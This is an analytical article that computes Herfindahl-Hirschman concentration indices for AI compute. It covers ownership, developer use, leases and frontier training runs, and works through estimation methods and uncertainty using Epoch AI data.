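Epoch AI's latest published ownership figures are for the end of 2025. Its reports give totals for Google, Meta, CoreWeave and xAI, and put Chinese customers at just over 5% of the world's compute. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the other totals from Epoch AI's data: just under 3.5 million H100e for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon and just over 1 million for Oracle. The calculation below uses 3.4 million for Microsoft and 1.1 million for Oracle.

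| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625.0 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17.0% | 289.0 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156.3 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132.3 |
| Oracle | 1.1 | 5.5% | 30.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 18.1 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 7.6 |
| **Seven named companies** | **15.7** | **78.5%** | **1,258** |
| Chinese customers together | 1.1 | 5.5% | see below |
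| Unattributed | 3.2 | 16.0% | see below |

The four largest owners hold 66% of the total (CR4) and the five largest hold 71.5% (CR5). Epoch AI's figure for the five is 71%, so the rounded inputs fit its data well. Google's share accounts for half of the index's 1,258 points. CoreWeave and xAI together add only 26, so even a large error in either company's total would hardly change the index.

The denominator matters more because it affects every share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the world total was about 1 million H100e too high until April 2026 because some of Oracle's chips were also counted as unattributed.

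### Bounding the unattributed remainder

The seven named companies leave 21.5% of the world's compute without a named owner. Many owners share the unattributed 16%. The most important are probably neoclouds, the smaller and newer cloud companies that focus on AI. There are at least dozens of them, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Other owners include businesses that buy their own chips, research organisations such as the US national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects. Nvidia uses that term for computing that governments outside the United States promote, though companies own most of it. The HHI depends on how these owners divide the 16%. Nobody has published that division, but we can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the index could reasonably take.

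The lower bound treats every unnamed owner as tiny, as Akimitsu does with "other" holders, so the index stays at 1,258 and the effective number is 7.9.

The upper bound requires a limit on how large an unnamed owner could be. Epoch AI considers CoreWeave the likely sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, and most of the unattributed compute comes from Nvidia chips, so it is reasonable to assume that no company in the unattributed 16% owns more than CoreWeave's 4.25%. xAI's 2.75% would be too low a limit because the data don't rule out an unnamed owner larger than xAI.

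Under such a limit, the index is highest when as many owners as possible are at the limit. To see why, take two owners with shares $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is at least as large as $b$, and move a small amount $e$ from the smaller to the larger. The sum of their squares changes by:

$$(a + e)^2 + (b - e)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2e(a - b) + 2e^2$$

This is always positive, so moving compute towards the larger owner raises the index until that owner reaches the limit. With a remainder $R$ and a limit $c$, let $m$ be the number of whole times that $c$ fits into $R$. The most the remainder can add is:

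$$m c^2 + (R - mc)^2$$

Here 4.25 fits into 16 three times and leaves 3.25. Three owners the size of CoreWeave and one with 3.25% would add 3 × 4.25² + 3.25², or about 65 points. A quicker upper bound on the sum of the squares is $R \times c$, or 16 × 4.25 = 68, since no owner's share exceeds $c$.

CoreWeave's rank is less useful for the Chinese customers, who own many Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's. The safest assumption for an upper bound is that one company owns the whole 5.5%, which adds 30 points and brings the bound to 1,258 + 65 + 30 = 1,353.

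| Treatment | Chinese customers add | Unattributed 16% adds | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny owners (lower bound) | 0 | 0 | 1,258 | 7.9 |
| Largest plausible owners (upper bound) | 30 | 65 | 1,353 | 7.4 |
| Each category squared as one owner (an error) | 30 | 256 | 1,545 | 6.5 |

The last row shows the result of squaring every share in the dataset, including the unattributed category. This treats the category as if it were a single company with 16% of the world's compute, more than Amazon has, and adds 256 points to the index, nearly as many as Microsoft does. The error grows with the square of the unattributed share.

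Squaring the Chinese category's combined share causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI stresses that the category does not mean ownership by the Chinese government. If the category consisted of ten companies of equal size, it would add 3 points to the index instead of 30. China should count as one holder only in an index of countries, which would also combine the American companies.

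The true value is probably near the lower bound. Tesla, one of the few owners in the unattributed category with a published figure, had 120,000 H100e in September 2025, about 0.6% of the year-end total. If no other owner in the category were larger, the category's 16% share would add less than 10 points to the index. CoreWeave has also cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in repeating this estimate, but if it is even roughly right, those markets cannot contain three more neoclouds of its size. The upper bound is not very sensitive to CoreWeave's rank. If unnamed owners could be as large as Oracle, it would rise only to about 1,375.

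### The hyperscalers' growing share

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Five companies with a combined share of 63% contribute at least 63² / 5, or 794 points, to the HHI, and with 71% they contribute at least 1,008. If the hyperscalers had divided their 63% in the same proportions as at the end of 2025, they would have contributed about 960 points, compared with 1,233 in the calculation above. The eight-point rise in their combined share would then have raised the index by more than a quarter.

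Part of the hyperscalers' lead comes from chips they design themselves. The five own around 60% of the computing power in Nvidia chips, which provide about two thirds of the world total, so Nvidia chips account for roughly 40 percentage points of the group's 71% share. Google's TPUs add nearly 20 points, and most of the rest comes from Trainium and AMD chips. The group's share of world computing power can therefore rise even when its share of Nvidia's sales is falling.

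Chip sales in 2026 give mixed evidence about whether the index is rising or falling. In the quarter ending in October, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data-center revenue, or about 56%, from its "Hyperscale" category, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This category may not match Epoch AI's five companies exactly. Revenue from the remaining customers, which include AI clouds and other businesses, grew by 195%, compared with 110% for data-center revenue as a whole, which would tend to reduce the hyperscalers' share. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, half as much TPU capacity as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. The effect on the index depends on how many of those chips went to Google and how many to Anthropic.

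## Computing the index for compute used by frontier developers

To get from ownership to use, an analyst has to add the compute each developer rents and subtract the compute its parent company uses for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic have no row in the ownership table because they rent nearly all of their compute, but OpenAI may well have used more than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own more compute than their AI developers use. About half of Google's AI computing power went to its cloud business in 2025, and much of Meta's ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram.

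### Estimating what each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chips available to each of five developers for research, training and inference in December 2025, including any that were idle.

The best evidence is for OpenAI, which has published the electrical power of the data centers it uses. That power was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same mix Nvidia was selling at the time, then divides the power by the watts each type of chip needs. This gives about 1.74 million H100e. A second method starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and gives 1.64 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

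Anthropic has published no such figure, so Epoch AI relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Roughly half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less per watt than Nvidia's newest, so each watt converts to fewer H100e, for a total of 1.19 million. A rival's memo is weak evidence, and this one implies that Anthropic had nearly three quarters as much power as OpenAI, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's. But the total can't be very small, because one Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic probably has to itself, held about 470,000 H100e.

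For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's whole operating fleet, about 3.4 million H100e, and estimates the laboratory's share of it. If $c$ is the fraction of the fleet that serves the cloud business, $d_c$ is DeepMind's share of that part and $d_i$ is its share of the rest, then DeepMind's overall share is:

$$c\,d_c + (1 - c)\,d_i = 0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

DeepMind gets a share of the cloud half because that half includes businesses' use of DeepMind's own model, Gemini. Google has disclosed the 50% figure, but the 35% and 57% involve a good deal of guesswork.

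Epoch AI similarly attributes about half of Meta's 1.7 million operating H100e to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus a small amount of rented capacity. SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because nearly all its chips were in two Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

### The index among five developers

| Developer | Compute used, Dec 2025 (million H100e) | Share of the five | Squared share | Share of 16 million worldwide | Squared share |
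|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| **Total** | **6.127** | **100%** | **2,219** | **38.3%** | **325** |

For the five developers, the HHI is about 2,219 and the effective number is 4.5. Most of the HHI comes from the decision to cover five developers, since five equal ones would score 2,000 and the differences between them add only 219 points. The index is also weak evidence of who leads, because it uses median estimates and the plausible ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap heavily.

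The index of 2,219 isn't comparable with the 1,258 for ownership, so it doesn't show that use is far more concentrated. The ownership index is calculated from shares of all the AI chips in the world, while this one is calculated from shares of five companies' chips.

The leading Chinese laboratories are still missing, which Epoch AI (2026) attributes to its greater familiarity with the US industry. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one, which allows a rough adjustment. If the same ratio held between these five developers and all Chinese developers together, the Chinese developers would have about 0.68 million H100e, a little more than SpaceXAI. Including them would shrink each American share by a tenth and reduce the five's contribution to about 1,797 points. The Chinese developers would add 100 points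 if they acted as one and perhaps 10 or 20 if they didn't, so the total would be between 1,800 and 1,900. The ratio is the weak step because it compares countries and may not hold for their leading laboratories.

Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute and the United States could not. Such pooling would raise the HHI by less than 100 points, although it would turn several small developers into a rival with more compute than SpaceXAI.

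### The index against world compute

The five developers had 38% of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide and contributed only about 325 points to the index. The 16 million figure assumes that chips take three months to install. If they take six, Epoch AI puts the operating total nearer 12 million, which would raise the five developers' share to 51% and their contribution to almost 580 points. This somewhat overstates the effect, since a longer delay would also reduce the operating fleets from which Epoch AI derives the figures for DeepMind and Meta.

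Nobody has a full account of the other 62%. Its users probably include smaller language model developers, companies that run openly downloadable models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. If each has only a small share, 325 is close to the true index for the world.

The remaining holders are not all small, because they include Google's and Meta's own advertising and recommendation systems. On Epoch AI's central estimates, these systems used roughly 0.7 million H100e at Google and 0.8 million at Meta, each more than SpaceXAI had. If the whole corporate group is counted as the holder, excluding only the cloud business's work for others, Google has about 2.3 million H100e and Meta 1.8 million. The same five companies then contribute about 527 points to the index. Counting by laboratory is right for comparing research capacity, but counting by corporate group is better for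 assessing who could redirect chips to frontier AI in an emergency.

Cloud companies' sales of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models raise a similar problem. Epoch AI follows the developers' accounts. It counts the compute behind sales of Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It leaves out the compute Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, because OpenAI didn't pay for it and received only 20% of the revenue. But in either case, the developer may be unable to move the chips behind these sales to research. An index of control should probably exclude them for both companies, which would cut Anthropic's total by about 10% and put the five-developer HHI at 2,233. Including them for both gives 2,331, if Microsoft's part is set at Epoch AI's high estimate of a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

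### What a lease does

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI initially estimated Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e.

Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures leaves SpaceXAI with 0.315 million and gives Anthropic 1.490 million. Their shares of the five change from 10.0% and 19.4% to 5.1% and 24.3%. The earlier formula for moving compute between two owners also works for a lease, with $a$ as the tenant's starting share, $b$ as the landlord's and $e$ as the amount leased:

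$$2e(a - b + e) = 2 \times 4.90 \times (19.42 - 10.04 + 4.90) \approx 140$$

The index rises to about 2,359, and the effective number falls from 4.5 to 4.2. With Epoch AI's later figure of about 280,000 H100e for Colossus 1, the rise would be about 128 points. If shares are measured against world compute, the larger figure adds only about 20 points. The ownership index does not change, because SpaceX still owns every chip.

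Under the formula, a lease raises the index if the tenant ends up with more compute than the landlord started with, and lowers it if the tenant ends up with less. SpaceX has also agreed to rent capacity to Reflection AI, a young model developer, for $150 million a month. At the price SpaceX charges Google for a similar arrangement, that would buy roughly 46,000 H100e. If Reflection had started with no compute, the deal would have lowered the index by about 14 points.

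This isolates the effect of the leases from other changes in 2026. SpaceX was also building quickly, and by the middle of the year Colossus 1 and 2 together held about 1.4 million H100e. Even after Anthropic took over Colossus 1, SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million left, far more than in December. Google's contract for about 280,000 H100e, starting in October, will take some of that. Google will then be renting compute from SpaceX while still renting compute to Anthropic.

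### The growing share of OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI also has estimates for the end of 2024, though it calls its figure for DeepMind's share of Google's fleet "a fairly unprincipled guess". In thousands of H100e, they are 420 for DeepMind, 384 for OpenAI, 248 for Meta's AI laboratory, 209 for Anthropic and 203 for xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called. The HHI among the five was about 2,194, almost the same as a year later. Yet their combined compute more than quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If installed chips grew as fast as chips sold, the five developers' share of the world total rose by about 40% and their contribution to the world index nearly doubled. An index of only the leading developers can't measure this growth relative to the rest of the world, because their shares in it always sum to 100%.

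Anthropic grew fastest, by a factor of 5.7, and OpenAI next, by 4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI has worked out what would happen if these two kept outgrowing the industry. You's "naïve illustration" starts with a joint share of 20%, slightly above the 18% that the December medians imply, and assumes that the pair's compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. After $t$ years their share is:

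$$S_t = 20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The two developers' combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five, which You rounds to about 80%. If they split that 80% equally, they would contribute 2 × 40² = 3,200 points to the world HHI, or about 3,310 if they kept their December 2025 proportions. Today, with a combined share of 20%, they contribute a little over 200. Their contribution would grow about sixteenfold because their share would quadruple and the index squares shares. The remaining 20% would add very little if it were spread across many users, and at most 400 points if one user had all of it. The effective number of users would be around three.

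The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's compute grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 3, the pair would have 39% after five years and contribute about 760 points. There is some reason to expect slower growth instead, because quarterly additions are doubling every nine months, or growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock slowed to that rate and the pair's compute still quadrupled each year, the pair would reach 80% in three years.

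Spending figures are consistent with rapid growth in computing capacity. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, and Anthropic's spending was nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Spending can rise faster than capacity when rental prices go up, as they did in 2026, or more slowly when newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The money increasingly comes from customers. The two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

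The assumption that the pair can grow independently of everyone else seems the least likely to last. On You's formula, their share would pass 100% in under six years. Well before that, they would have to rent chips that other companies want to keep, or wait for the industry to make more. You estimates that once the leading developers' growth depends on total production, quadrupling their compute every year would require investment in AI chips and data centers to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that finance is unlikely to be the obstacle in the near term.

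Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. He forecasts that the two companies will take about 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, partly because of contracts already signed.

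Those shares alone don't produce a majority. The pair would have 31.5 of the first 80 gigawatts, from 30% of 30 and 45% of 50. To hold half of all 150 gigawatts, they would need about 62% of the capacity added in 2028, and more if older chips count too. Capacity added in 2028 counts for more because newer chips do more per watt, but the pair's share that year would still have to be well above half. Patel thinks it will be, because the two companies can outbid everyone else. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt on capacity that rents for $10 million to $15 million. Two equal companies with just over half of world compute would contribute at least 1,250 points to the HHI.

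Patel also gives reasons why it might not happen. Renting 70% of the world's compute could push the price to between $25 million and $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much at any price. If safety concerns or regulation kept OpenAI and Anthropic from releasing their best models, their revenue per megawatt would stall and they would lose their advantage in bidding for compute. Patel counts Amazon's sales of Anthropic's models as Anthropic's compute, which makes the pair's share somewhat larger than a strict test of control would.

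## Computing the index for frontier training runs

An index of training runs counts finished models instead of chips, so it doesn't require estimates of who owns or rents which data center. It does require a list of runs, and the result depends on how an analyst draws up and weights that list. The procedure is:

1. Choose a cut-off that separates frontier runs from smaller ones.
2. Choose a time window, such as all models released in one year.
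3. Assign each run to a developer, and divide joint projects among the partners.
4. Count every run equally, or weight each by its training compute.
5. Convert the developers' totals to percentage shares, square them and add.

### Where the frontier starts

The cut-off for including a training run can be a rank or a fixed number of operations. Epoch AI's public database, the main source on training runs, uses both. It calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release, and "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed for a top-ten place rises as runs grow, but a model keeps the "frontier" label after larger ones overtake it. The choice of ten is a convention, and *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, uses the top five instead.

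An analyst can also set the cut-off relative to the largest run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three such models a year.

Some writers use "frontier" much more loosely. Akimitsu's developer index of about 490 covers 164 models from 2025 alone. Epoch AI labels only 138 models as frontier in a database that goes back to 1950, so Akimitsu's sample must include many models far below the top ten. A longer list usually includes more small developers, which lowers the index.

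The time window matters most when runs are weighted by compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If developers complete the same number of frontier runs every year, the last year of a three-year window supplies about 81% of the compute (25/31) but only a third of the runs.

### Counting runs or weighting them by compute

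Suppose developer A trains one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B trains two of 10²⁶ and C trains ten of 10²⁵.

| Developer | Runs | Share by count | Total compute (FLOP) | Share by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7.7% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 62.5% |
| B | 2 | 15.4% | 2 × 10²⁶ | 25.0% |
| C | 10 | 76.9% | 1 × 10²⁶ | 12.5% |
| **HHI** | | **6,213** | | **4,688** |
| **Effective number** | | **1.6** | | **2.1** |

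Which developer leads depends on the measure and the cut-off. Across all 13 runs, C leads by count and A leads by compute. Raising the cut-off to 10²⁶ FLOP removes C. B then leads by count (HHI 5,556), while A still leads by compute (HHI 5,918).

Weighting runs by compute is better for measuring who controls large resources. Counting runs is easier because it only requires knowing whether each run is above the cut-off.

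The compute used in joint projects has to be divided among the participants. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* calculates national shares from Epoch AI's data and divides each multinational model equally among its countries, so that its compute counts once. The same rule works for developers. If B had trained one of its two runs jointly with C, an equal split would leave each with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the HHI would be 4,609. Crediting the whole run to both would count its compute twice, which would raise the total from 8 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lower the HHI to 4,074.

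The analyst must also decide which organisations to count as one developer. Epoch AI counts Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind separately, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's data, counts DeepMind's work as Google's.

### Estimating the size of an undisclosed run

Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Developers report some of these figures, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to work out the rest.

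The preferred method is to count the operations. A language model processes its training text in tokens, and for each token it performs about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, for a total of six. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, counting repeats, the training compute is:

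$$C \approx 6ND$$

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, $N$ is the number in use.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice (typically 30–50% in large runs). Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B to try both methods. The model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the first method, and its 1.72 million chip-hours give 7.7 × 10²³ by the second, about 8% less.

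For the most secretive developers, Epoch AI often has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, fits a curve for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. When Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

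Estimating training compute from benchmark scores gives efficient developers too large a share. DeepSeek-V2 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 times as high. Training methods also improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for this reason. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they do extra computation when answering.

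### The index from published lists

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is long enough to calculate an index from. In mid-2025 it included 33 models from 12 developers, the earliest being OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, and had compute estimates for 25 of them.

| Developer | Models | Share by count | Models with an estimate | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Share by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
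| OpenAI | 8 | 24.2% | 4 | 14.5 | 11.7% |
| Google | 6 | 18.2% | 2 | 6.6 | 5.3% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 5 | 28.6 | 23.0% |
| xAI | 2 | 6.1% | 2 | 49.0 | 39.5% |
| Meta | 2 | 6.1% | 2 | 9.0 | 7.2% |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2 | 6.1% | 2 | 4.8 | 3.9% |
| Mistral | 2 | 6.1% | 2 | 3.2 | 2.6% |
| Inflection | 2 | 6.1% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6% |
| ByteDance, Nvidia, Aramco, Huawei | 1 each | 3.0% each | 1 each | 6.5 together | 5.2% together |
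| **HHI** | **33** | **1,368** | **25** | **124.2** | **2,336** |

OpenAI leads by count and xAI by compute, as in the invented example. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37% of the compute in the table. Without it, Anthropic would lead by compute and the HHI would be about 1,980. xAI's lead also doesn't reflect its overall resources. At the end of 2024, shortly before Grok-3 came out, xAI had the least compute of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's data.

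The eight models without estimates are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Leaving them out lowers both companies' shares and overstates the index. If each used the same amount of compute, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the HHI would be between about 1,950 and 2,180. OpenAI would overtake xAI if its four missing models averaged more than about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. That seems high for an average, but the available data can't rule it out.

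Epoch AI's count includes three debatable models. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth at the time, and OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on top of existing large models. Without o1 and o3, OpenAI and Google would tie at six models each and the HHI would fall to 1,259.

Epoch AI found another 22 models that might have passed 10²⁵ FLOP but could not confirm them. If each came from a different developer not already counted, the HHI by count would be about 570. If OpenAI had made all 22, it would be about 3,260. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the index depends on models near the cut-off.

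Newer counts exist only for the broader category of notable models, which qualify through benchmark records, citations, heavy use, training cost or historical importance. In Stanford HAI's list for 2025, OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, and fifteen other organisations had between one and four each. The 20 organisations' shares of the 90 entries give an HHI of 995 and an effective number of about ten.

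This index measures who publishes noteworthy models, including small ones, so the fall from 1,368 to 995 is not evidence that frontier training became less concentrated. The chart also seems to count some joint models more than once. Universities have nine entries, but Stanford HAI classifies only six of the year's 95 notable models as academic work or industry–academia collaborations.

A compute-weighted index for the newest frontier runs is harder to calculate because several leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models and training datasets. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, there must be larger runs that outsiders can't measure.

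### A fixed cut-off over time

As training runs grow, many more models pass any fixed compute threshold. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023 alone, according to Epoch AI. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* records that developers announced about two models above that level each month in 2024.

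Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That spring, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that there would be 24 such models by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38, and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, also that spring, predicted around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 figure ranged from 61 in its low scenario to 528 in its high one, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many of them train models near the frontier.

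This growth can lower the index even if the leaders keep their lead. Suppose three developers each train one run of 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly at the cut-off, so the HHI is 3,333. Two years later, after fivefold growth each year, the same three each train a run of 25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 27 newcomers each train one of 10²⁵ FLOP. The HHI falls to about 1,828.

| Method, two years later | Runs included | HHI |
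|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, by count | 30 | 333 |
| Fixed cut-off, by compute | 30 | 1,828 |
| Only runs above 10% of the largest, by either weighting | 3 | 3,333 |

By count, measured concentration has fallen by nine tenths, although no newcomer has come close to the leaders. Weighting by compute reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. A cut-off that rises with the largest run avoids the distortion but leaves very few runs to measure. With only three runs, the HHI by count can only be 3,333, 5,556 or 10,000, so a single release can change it sharply. A top-ten list is similarly limited, because ten runs can't give an HHI below 1,000 by count.

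Newcomers matter, for example, to a regulator who worries about any model above a certain level of capability and needs to know how many developers can build one. A fixed cut-off suits that purpose, but a relative cut-off is better for measuring who leads.

### What final runs leave out

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before it, the company runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to final runs. They combined an earlier estimate for OpenAI with the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

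For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each released model and converted it to money:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

If a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses Nvidia H800 chips at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, it takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

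| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Among these three companies, the HHI is about 8,700 by R&D spending and 8,000 by spending on final runs. MiniMax ranks third by the first measure and second by the other. Spending on final runs might generally understate the leaders' advantage because, as Denain and Wu suggest, a company that is catching up can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

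Three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the estimates are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending. Excluding the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's ratio to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo experiments.

These are also shares of spending, not of operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If final runs achieved twice the utilization of other R&D work, their 9.6% share of OpenAI's spending would correspond to about 17.5% of its operations. An index of final runs would still omit more than four fifths of OpenAI's R&D computation.

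The missing experiments also affect the quality of the final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that it lacked better training methods that other laboratories had found. Weighting by compute gives a wasteful run more influence on the index than an efficient one of equal quality.

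A count of training runs can also miss reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Developers usually apply it to a model that has already been through its main training. Epoch AI treats the result as the same run in its projections, so DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and the V3 model it was built on count as one. This avoids counting dozens of minor variants, but a developer could use an enormous amount of compute to improve an old model without adding a run. Weighting by compute would capture that only if someone estimated the extra training, and Epoch AI has separate figures for such later training, which it calls fine-tuning, for just 7% of the models in its database. In the invented example, if B used another 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, it would match A and the true HHI would be about 4,215, but an index that missed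 this training would stay at 4,688.

Models that a company keeps to itself appear in the database only if the company reveals that they exist. A developer might use such a model for its own research, or to generate training data for a smaller model that it sells. In the second case, the index would include only the smaller model's training run. Estimates of total compute use include this work, but they can't separate it from the compute used to serve customers.

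## Handling uncertain and out-of-date shares

Nearly every share in these indices is an estimate. Because the Herfindahl index squares shares, calculating it from each company's average possible share gives a result that is too low on average. If a company's share is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, its average share is 20%, which contributes 400 points to the index. But its true contribution is either 100 or 900 points, which average 500.

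### The missing variance

The general result takes two lines. Write each holder's uncertain share as its mean plus an error, $S_i = \mu_i + e_i$, where the error averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2$. Then:

$$E[S_i^2] = \mu_i^2 + 2\mu_i E[e_i] + E[e_i^2] = \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2$$

Adding over all holders gives:

$$E[HHI] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2$$

The expected HHI equals the HHI of the expected shares plus the sum of the variances of the shares. This holds even if the errors are correlated, because the HHI formula contains no products of different holders' shares.

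Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the five frontier developers' compute, in millions of H100e, are 1.25 to 2.19 for OpenAI, 1.01 to 2.55 for Google DeepMind, 0.84 to 1.72 for Anthropic, 0.61 to 1.64 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.55 to 0.70 for SpaceXAI. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), DeepMind's share has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, SpaceXAI's about 1 and the others' about 4 each. The variances add up to roughly 90 points, so the expected HHI is about 2,300, compared with 2,219 when calculated from the medians. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so the higher expected HHI means the developers are probably less equal than the medians suggest.

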